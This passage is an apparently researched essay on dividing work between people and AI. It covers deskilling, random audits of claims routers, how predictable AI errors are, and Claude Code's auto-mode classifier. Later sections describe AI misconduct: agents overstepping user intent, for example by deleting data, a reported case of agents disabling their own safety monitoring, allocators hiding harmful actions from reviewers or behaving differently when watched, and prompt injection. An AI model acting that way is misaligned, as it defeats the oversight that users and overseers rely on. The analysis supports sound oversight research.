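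The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill that old. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when the AI was off. The doctors may also have looked less carefully because they were busier. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many procedures as before. The patients also differed between the two periods, though the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

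The doctors in this study had AI assistance, but they examined every patient themselves, and no software decided which patients they would see. Software that assigned cases might do less harm, because people would handle their cases without AI, or more, because they would get no practice on the rest. The doctors still did 47 percent of their later procedures without AI, so if AI did cause the drop, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

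An insurer could overestimate its model by comparing it with clerks who have already lost practice, instead of with how they performed at the start. In the study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the AI arrived. In the later period, they found them in 22.4 percent without AI and 25.3 percent with it. The AI looks beneficial compared with the later rate without AI, but not compared with the original rate.

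The deferral rule could make this worse. Suppose the clerks are right on 80 percent of hail claims and the model on 81 percent. The router sends all of them to the model, and after two years without practice the clerks are right on only 75 percent. If a change in the claims then lowers the model's accuracy to 78 percent, the router will still follow the rule correctly by sending them to the model, but the office will get fewer right than it would with clerks who had stayed in practice.

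The evidence on people who are still learning comes from a randomized experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group was not reliably faster at the tasks.

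This was also a test of assistance, since the developers saw the whole job and chose what to ask the AI. Four of them came close to dividing the work by task. They began by asking the AI one or two questions and ended by letting it write all the code. They averaged 35 percent on the quiz, largely because they had not mastered any of the concepts in the second task. We would expect the same result if a router had given that task to the AI, but four people who chose to work this way are very weak evidence. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much anyone would know a year later.

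Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, described how 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, the consultants worked for Boston Consulting Group and had to recommend which of three brands a fictional company should invest in. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that about 27 percent handed nearly the whole problem to the AI and that 44 percent of those accepted its answer unchanged. The researchers concluded that these consultants gained no skill. Another 14 percent did the analysis themselves and asked the AI specific questions, which deepened their knowledge of the business. The remaining 60 percent worked with the AI throughout and mainly got better at using it.

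The consultants chose their own way of working, and the more diligent ones might have learned more whichever way they chose. The study drew on recorded interactions and interviews about a single task. It had a category for people who let the AI choose what to do and then did it themselves, but that category "remained empty," so the study offers no direct evidence about machine allocation.

Evidence over several years is rarer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite student competitions. People who were improving slowly for other reasons may have turned to AI more, and again, nobody assigned the users their problems.

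Together, these studies make it plausible that people learn little from work an AI does for them, but they don't show how much skill people would lose under a router. Some losses wouldn't matter, just as few offices now need staff who can do long division. The clerks' skill with ordinary claims matters if they have to check the model's work, talk to customers who want a person, or take over when the router fails. It may also help them with difficult claims. Bainbridge argued that removing the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. For example, a clerk who seldom sees honest claims may find it harder to recognize a dishonest one.

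### Why clerks can't see what is missing

Suppose 50 of the insurer's 1,000 weekly claims are fraudulent, and the model sends 40 of them to the clerks. Fraud then makes up 20 percent of the 200 claims the clerks see but 5 percent of all 1,000. A clerk who judged from her own work would think fraud was four times as common as it is.

Suppose a fraud ring starts submitting 30 claims a week with convincing photographs, in place of 30 honest ones, and the model pays them all with high confidence. Fraud has risen by 60 percent, but the clerks still see 200 claims, 40 of them fraudulent, as before. If they had received a random fifth of all claims instead, about six of the new ones would have reached them every week, and one of the clerks might have noticed that the photographs looked alike.

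Neither more skill nor a weekly report from the model would solve this, because the report would count the 30 claims as honest. Bainbridge also doubted that keeping records makes people attentive, since operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### When the share of positive cases changes

Routing also changes how often people's cases contain what they are looking for, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

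Radiologists show the same effect. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe mixed 50 mammograms with cancer into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half of the women had cancer, they missed 12 percent.

A router splits cases into two groups with very different shares of positives. In MASAI, about one in 14 women on the double-reading list had a cancer that screening detected, compared with about one in 1,000 on the single-reading list. Readers may therefore miss a larger share of the cancers on the single-reading list, even if the images are equally difficult. People who get mostly suspicious cases may also raise more false alarms, because they come to expect positives.

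But in the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, people made more errors on the kind of image they saw more often. They were sorting images into two kinds, whereas Wolfe's participants were searching for something rare. An insurer can't assume that either pattern will hold for its clerks, so it should measure their accuracy on the claims the router sends them.

### Random audits

The main remedy for lost overview is to have people decide a random sample of the cases that the machine kept. The size of the sample depends on how low an error rate the organization wants to establish. If the machine gets a share p of its cases wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is

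(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. So if people check n cases and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. The table shows how long this checking takes for claims that take an hour each and for mammograms that a radiologist reads at 50 an hour.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases to check, with no errors found | Time for claims | Time for mammograms |
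|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 60 | 60 hours | just over 1 hour |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 300 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 3,000 hours | 60 hours |
| 1 in 5,000 | about 15,000 | 15,000 hours | 300 hours |

All five clerks would need 15 weeks to check 3,000 claims, and one clerk working full time would need 75. By then the insurer might have replaced the model, in which case it would have to start again. If the clerks found a single error, they would need about 4,700 claims to support the same conclusion.

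A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate for one kind of claim. If the 3,000 claims were spread evenly over 20 kinds, there would be 150 of each, enough to rule out an error rate above 2 percent for any one kind. The insurer would do better to sample more heavily where errors are costly or the claims have recently changed, and to weight the results accordingly when estimating the overall rate.

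The calculation assumes that the auditors catch every error. The prevalence effect suggests that they won't, because errors would be very rare in their sample. If they miss 30 percent, ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,300 claims. The insurer could estimate how many they miss by planting claims that it knows the model got wrong, which would also make errors less rare. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling clerks that some errors are planted, and afterwards which ones, should reduce that problem. However, the insurer can only plant kinds of mistakes that somebody already knows about.

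Audits can also provide practice if clerks decide each claim before they see the model's answer, which keeps them from just agreeing with it. When a clerk and the model differ, a second clerk can decide the claim, so that the first learns whether she was right. Bainbridge similarly suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If the five clerks shared 40 audit claims a week, each would get eight ordinary claims, in roughly the same mix as the model handles.

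Audits take up the clerks' time, which leads to more errors on other claims. In the example from the beginning, the clerks get 85 percent of the doubtful claims right and the model gets 60 percent. If the clerks spend 40 hours a week on audits, the model has to settle 40 more of those claims, and the office makes ten more errors. The audit would catch about one error. It is worth doing only if it gives warning of larger failures or preserves skills that the office will need, and otherwise the insurer should hire a sixth clerk.

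If practice were the only goal, old claims with known outcomes would be better, since a supervisor could choose instructive ones and clerks would get immediate feedback. But they can't restore the clerks' overview, which depends on seeing this week's claims.

### Could a router build skill?

A router could choose cases for what people would learn from them, as well as sending people what the machine can't do. A new claims clerk might start with windshields, move on to dents, and get a possibly staged collision once she was reliable on both. If her records showed that she misread hail claims only under old policies, a pattern a busy supervisor might never notice, the router could send her several such claims in a row.

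Giving people practice on cases the machine handles better reduces accuracy in the short run. Suppose a junior clerk judges 60 percent of possibly staged collisions correctly and the model judges 75 percent correctly. A router that picks the more accurate party for each claim will never send her one of these collisions. If she would stay at 60 percent for her first 100 collisions and then reach 90 percent, training her would lead to 15 extra errors at first. Her next 100 collisions would make up for them, and those after that would be a net gain. A senior clerk could prevent most of the early errors by checking her work, but that would take the senior clerk's time. Training is worthwhile only if the junior clerk stays long enough.

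The experiment in Peru may have involved the same trade-off. The algorithm gave novices a larger share of the complex cases than the managers did. Novices might have learned more as a result, but the experiment measured finished cases, not learning.

The closest evidence that software can choose work that helps people learn comes from education. James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher reviewed 50 evaluations of computer tutors in 2016 and found that the tutors typically raised test scores by about two thirds of a standard deviation over conventional teaching. Many of these tutors select exercises to suit the student, but they also give hints and explanations, so the gain can't be attributed to the choice of exercises alone. A student's mistakes also harm nobody else, whereas a wrongly refused claim costs a customer money. These results make it worth trying a router that選 cases to teach staff, but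 they don't show that one would work in an office whose main aim is to settle claims.

### A study lasting years

To find out what machine allocation does to skill and overview, a large insurer would have to assign clerks at random to different streams of claims for at least two years, including both new and experienced clerks. It could compare four arrangements:

- Clerks receive a random mix of all claims.
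- Clerks receive only the claims on which the router expects them to add the most.
- Clerks receive those claims for four fifths of their time and random audit claims for the rest.
- The router also selects claims for what each clerk would learn from them.

Every six months, all the clerks would decide the same set of new claims without AI. The set should include ordinary and difficult claims, and the results for each kind should be reported separately, because a clerk might improve on one while getting worse on the other. If scores varied by about 10 points from clerk to clerk, the insurer would need about 64 people in each group to detect a 5-point difference reliably. If 30 percent left within two years, it would have to start with about 370 clerks across all the groups. To answer the question for both new and experienced clerks, it would need about 370 of each.

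The researchers should test overview separately. They could ask clerks what share of all claims was fraudulent, or which kinds had become more common, and compare the answers with a large audit. They could also introduce a fault into a simulated copy of the router, give each group the claims it would then receive, and record how long it took anyone to notice. If the third group did as well as the first on both tests, a fifth of the clerks' time would be enough to protect them. If its members kept their skill but still missed the fault, the insurer would need another way to watch the claims the model keeps.

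## Overseeing agents whose errors people can no longer predict

An audit shows the insurer where its model went wrong last month, but this helps people decide what to delegate next month only if the model's errors follow a pattern they can learn. If AI systems improve while their remaining errors become harder to predict, people will be worse at choosing what to delegate and at checking an AI system that makes the choice for them.

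### Do people know less about where AI fails?

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as changing a schedule. They also measured how difficult people expected the questions to be. The models got fewer of the difficult questions right, so people's expectations were a useful guide. But GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on the medium and hard questions, with no clear progress on the easy ones. Except on science questions, the researchers found almost no level of difficulty at which a person could safely assume that a model was right. Someone who has watched a model correctly add two 50-digit numbers will trust it to add 3,913 and 92, but it may get that wrong.

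Early models often gave no usable answer to questions they couldn't handle, while later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found that people asked to judge the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognized as hard. Most of the participants were not experts, and the study left out models that, like today's agents, use tools or reason at length.

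Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize from one of a model's answers to another. Participants estimated a model's chance of answering a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected almost 19,000 of these judgments, trained a small language model to predict them, and compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight AI models. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched the predicted beliefs best when mistaken trust and mistaken distrust counted equally, but worst when mistaken trust counted 99 times as much as mistaken distrust.

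The second result is weaker than it seems. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca, a far less capable model, scored 0.392. Because errors are weighted so heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trusted the model on questions it got wrong. The scores imply that people gave both models a little over a 60 percent chance of being right on those questions. The beliefs were also simulated, and were formed after a single answer, whereas a clerk may see thousands.

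Vafa and colleagues also proved that one model can do at least as well as another on every question and still do worse in practice, if people choose which questions to ask. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. People who see the second model solve multivariable problems may give it single-variable ones too, and get wrong answers. The first model's users avoid these errors because they don't ask it calculus questions.

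Later work doesn't show a steady decline in how well people can predict AI errors. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences. They were more accurate on predictions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible, but their confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong, and the researchers found no single reason for this. Someone assigning puzzles by human difficulty would have kept these from Sol, although it could solve most of them.

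The premise is therefore plausible for people who generalize from a few impressive answers, but unproven for people who know both the work and the model, such as the quiz players, who delegated well. None of these studies followed the same people as one model replaced another. Researchers could test the premise directly by asking experienced users to predict which tasks each new model will fail, and checking whether their predictions get better or worse. They would need thousands of tasks, because a model that fails 2 percent of the time fails only four in 200. Because failures are so rare, users will also learn slowly where a good model fails.

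### What it costs to misjudge a better model

Poor predictions matter less when there are fewer errors to predict. Suppose a model gets 100 of the insurer's 1,000 claims wrong, and the clerks know it well enough that the 200 claims they choose to check include 70 of the errors. If they correct those, 30 errors remain. A newer model gets ten claims wrong, and the clerks have no idea which, so the 200 they check include only two of the errors. Once they correct those, customers are still better off than before, because eight errors remain instead of 30.

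This reasoning works only if the average error costs about the same as before. At $1,000 per error, the total cost falls from $30,000 to $8,000. But if the insurer trusts the new model with larger payments and the average error costs $10,000, the total rises to $80,000. If an agent can change records or send money, one error could cost more than years of savings.

People may also relax faster than the model improves. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, analyze this with a mathematical model. A worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker reviews the result for t hours. If the AI succeeds by itself with probability a, the project succeeds with probability

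1 − (1 − a) · e^(−t)

The worker chooses t to complete as many successful projects as possible in the available time, but has to rely on a belief about a. In the example below, which uses invented figures, setting up a project takes an hour and the worker has 100 hours. The worker overestimates how quickly the AI improves with size, by the same factor in every row.

| AI's success rate | Worker's belief | Review per project | Successful projects | Successful projects with an accurate belief |
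|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 69 minutes | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 28% | 39 minutes | 32 | 33 |
| 20% | 50% | none | 20 | 36 |
| 50% | 88% | none | 50 | 50 |

When the AI's success rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent, the number of successful projects falls from 32 to 20, fewer than the worker would complete without AI. At 50 percent the loss disappears, because starting a new project is then a better use of the worker's time than reviewing the last one. A large enough overestimate of the AI always produces such a dip, as Qi and Wang prove, while an underestimate only slows the gains.

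The paper contains no experiment, so it doesn't show how common such dips are. It also treats a failed project as worthless rather than harmful. A worker whose AI fails half the time would be unwise to skip the review if a failure might erase a customer's records.

Qi and Wang doubt that experience will correct these beliefs. A model's performance varies from task to task, and new models keep replacing the ones people know. People also often learn whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice.

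### The oversight dilemma

If people do get worse at predicting AI errors, they face a dilemma, which follows in four steps:

1. To decide well what to hand to an AI, people have to predict where it will fail.
2. If their predictions get worse while a machine's hold up, the machine will allocate better than they do, and the performance case for letting it allocate gets stronger.
3. To check the machine's allocation, people have to know which cases it should have sent them.
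4. This requires the knowledge they have lost, so their means of checking the allocator are weakest when they have most reason to rely on it.

The argument depends on the machine's predictions being accurate, but Barkan and colleagues found that newer models are not generally better at judging their own abilities. If people and machines are both poor at judging what machines can do, letting machines divide the work gains little.

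The last step also leaves out that people can recognize errors they did not predict. A supervisor who never expected the model to misread an old hail policy can still see the mistake once someone opens the file. Random audits therefore work even when nobody knows where to look. But the person has to recognize the error, which participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues often failed to do, and find it in time. An audit on Friday is too late if an agent deleted a database on Monday. The dilemma is therefore most serious where errors are hard to recognize or impossible to undo.

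### Auto mode in Claude Code

Software developers already face a version of this problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that could change something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests. The company says that after enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

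In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second model, a classifier, decides instead. Reading files and editing those inside the project need no approval. The classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs toward blocking. If the first judgment is to block, it reasons through the action more carefully before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and involve the user.

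The classifier thus decides which actions get the user's attention, but people still set the policy. Anthropic specifies more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as disabling logs or mass-deleting stored data, and users can add rules, exceptions and a list of systems they trust.

By August, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

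Having the testers check the classifier's work would have added almost nothing. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so together they would have caught 89.6 percent.

The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. Their results also reflect the repetitiveness of the requests more than people's ability to judge an agent. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. People apparently do pay attention when an agent asks them less often and about something larger.

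Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those its safety system had flagged, an AI grader found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval for their most sensitive work, where serious harm is more likely, so differences in the work may explain part of the gap.

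The classifier compares less well with a careful human reviewer. In March, it let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work knows whether that includes deleting its history, but the classifier has to guess. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that someone who does examine every action might be worse off with it.

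In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but notes that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from running an outside software package that turns out to be malicious.

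### What remains with the user

Some decisions stay with people because the software requires it. For example, Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Users have also set their own limits on what agents do unsupervised, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but personally checks comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health doesn't let the agent send messages to other people by itself. Chad Kunsman of the payroll company Gusto, who says "you're still responsible for what happens," checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure.

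These lines depend on how much harm an error could do and who would suffer it, not on predicting which command the agent will get wrong. People can often judge that harm without understanding the model. But Kunsman chose when to leave auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, so many users will start in it without making such a choice.

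### An allocator with a stake in the outcome

These tests measure accuracy, but an allocator may also stand to gain from keeping certain cases away from people. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of which a careful person would refuse as harmful, and an allocator decides which actions that person sees. One allocator sorts 20 actions wrongly at random, so on average it hides 0.2 of the ten harmful ones. A second sorts only the ten harmful actions wrongly. The second is more accurate, at 99 percent compared with 98 percent, but it lets every harmful action through.

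If a developer trains an agent to decide which of its actions to ask people about, rewards it for finishing tasks, and refusals stop it from finishing, training may favor versions that don't ask about the actions people would refuse. This could happen even if the agent doesn't want anything in the human sense. A clerk who is paid by the claim and picks which of her claims a supervisor will check has a similar reason to leave out the doubtful ones.

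Better predictions reduce ordinary errors, but here they could make matters worse, because the agent would know more exactly which actions to hide. Overall accuracy is also misleading, so the insurer would have to weigh errors by the harm they do and check whether they are skewed in one direction. A random audit of 100 of the 1,000 actions would have about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of the ten, but the agent must not be able to influence the sample or act differently when somebody is checking. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported two incidents in October 2026 in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work, and it had no satisfying explanation for them.

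Separating the allocator from the agent removes the most direct stake in the decision. Anthropic also shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, because the agent's own messages could persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of earlier actions made the classifier worse at catching agents that had overstepped.

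Companies have stakes too. Anthropic sells the agent, which would be less useful if the classifier blocked too much. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This commercial interest is a good reason to want outsiders to repeat the tests, though it doesn't discredit the company's figures.

### Why a second model may miss the same errors

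A separate allocator can be free of any stake and still share the agent's blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the errors of different language models are. They started from an existing measure that corrects for chance. Two unrelated models that are each right on 90 percent of questions will both be right on 81 percent and both be wrong on 1 percent, so their results will match on 82 percent. The measure is the extra agreement as a share of the most there could be:

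(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models' results match on 91 percent of questions, the measure is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Out of 1,000 questions, both models are then wrong on 55, compared with the ten expected by chance. If one model checked the other's work by answering the same questions, it would also be wrong on 55 of the 100 questions that the other got wrong. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by using the probabilities that models give to each answer and by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement.

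Researchers compared the errors of 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The more capable the models were, the more similar their errors became, even among models from different developers. The researchers also had nine models grade other models' written answers, and all nine gave higher grades to models that resembled them. One Qwen model judged that a smaller Qwen model had answered 71 percent of the questions correctly and a Llama model 67 percent. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

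This gives some reason to worry about auto mode, in which one Claude model, the classifier, reviews the actions of another. Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that at launch the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whichever model the user had chosen for the main session. But a multiple-choice exam is a poor guide to how well a model can judge a command. The classifier has a different task and different information from the agent, and recognizing a dangerous command may be easier than doing the work well. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the commands the classifier missed would have been caught by another company's model.

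### Three ways to keep control

If people can't predict an agent's errors, they could have a separate system decide how to divide tasks between the agent and people, set categories of tasks that always go to a person, or limit what they delegate. Each option depends on different assumptions.

A separate allocator has to make different errors from the agent, have no stake in the result and be out of the agent's reach. It doesn't need to be the same kind of model as the agent. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model to predict, from the questions alone, which ones each model would answer correctly. Both predicted Qwen's results about equally well, and the same was true for Llama's, so an allocator from another model family might predict an agent's errors almost as well as one from the same family. To measure the benefit of using a different family, researchers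 could collect an agent's dangerous actions and compare how many get past a classifier from the same company, one from another company, and both together.

Fixed categories work only if people can name the gravest cases in advance and ordinary software can recognize them. Claude Code supports such categories by applying users' rules for blocking an action or asking about it before the classifier runs, according to Anthropic. Engineers at Nuro use such rules to forbid certain kinds of mass deletion outright. The method also depends on people carefully reviewing the requests that reach them. Asking less often would help, but perhaps not enough, since the testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. An organization could check how many of its past incidents fell into categories that somebody had written down beforehand. If nobody foresaw most of them, better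 lists would have only limited value.

Limits on delegation require the least knowledge of the AI. Suppose the insurer's agent can pay at most $2,000 on a claim and $50,000 in a week. However strange its errors are, it can't lose more than $50,000 a week through payments. The insurer needs to know what the agent has access to, but not where it will fail or whether it has a stake. Willison favors this approach, giving agents no access to data or tools they could use to do serious harm.

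However, the limits have to hold, and Willison himself remarks that the newest models are very good at finding ways through firewalls. Limits also prevent some useful work, since an agent that can't touch the live system can't repair it at three in the morning. Judging this approach requires evidence about security, such as whether determined attackers can get an agent past its limits, and about how much work the insurer would lose at each level of access.

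An experiment could compare all three arrangements on copies of real systems. One team would write the categories and set the limits, and another team, which hadn't seen them, would plant the dangerous actions. If the classifier alone missed 11 percent and the fixed categories reduced that to 5 percent, researchers would need about 320 planted actions per arrangement to detect the difference reliably. The planted actions would have to be rare, and people would have to work with the agent for weeks, because their attention depends on how often it requests approval. The researchers should record how much harm each missed action would have done, as well as how many got through, because missing 20 small mistakes could be much safer than missing the deletion of every customer's records.
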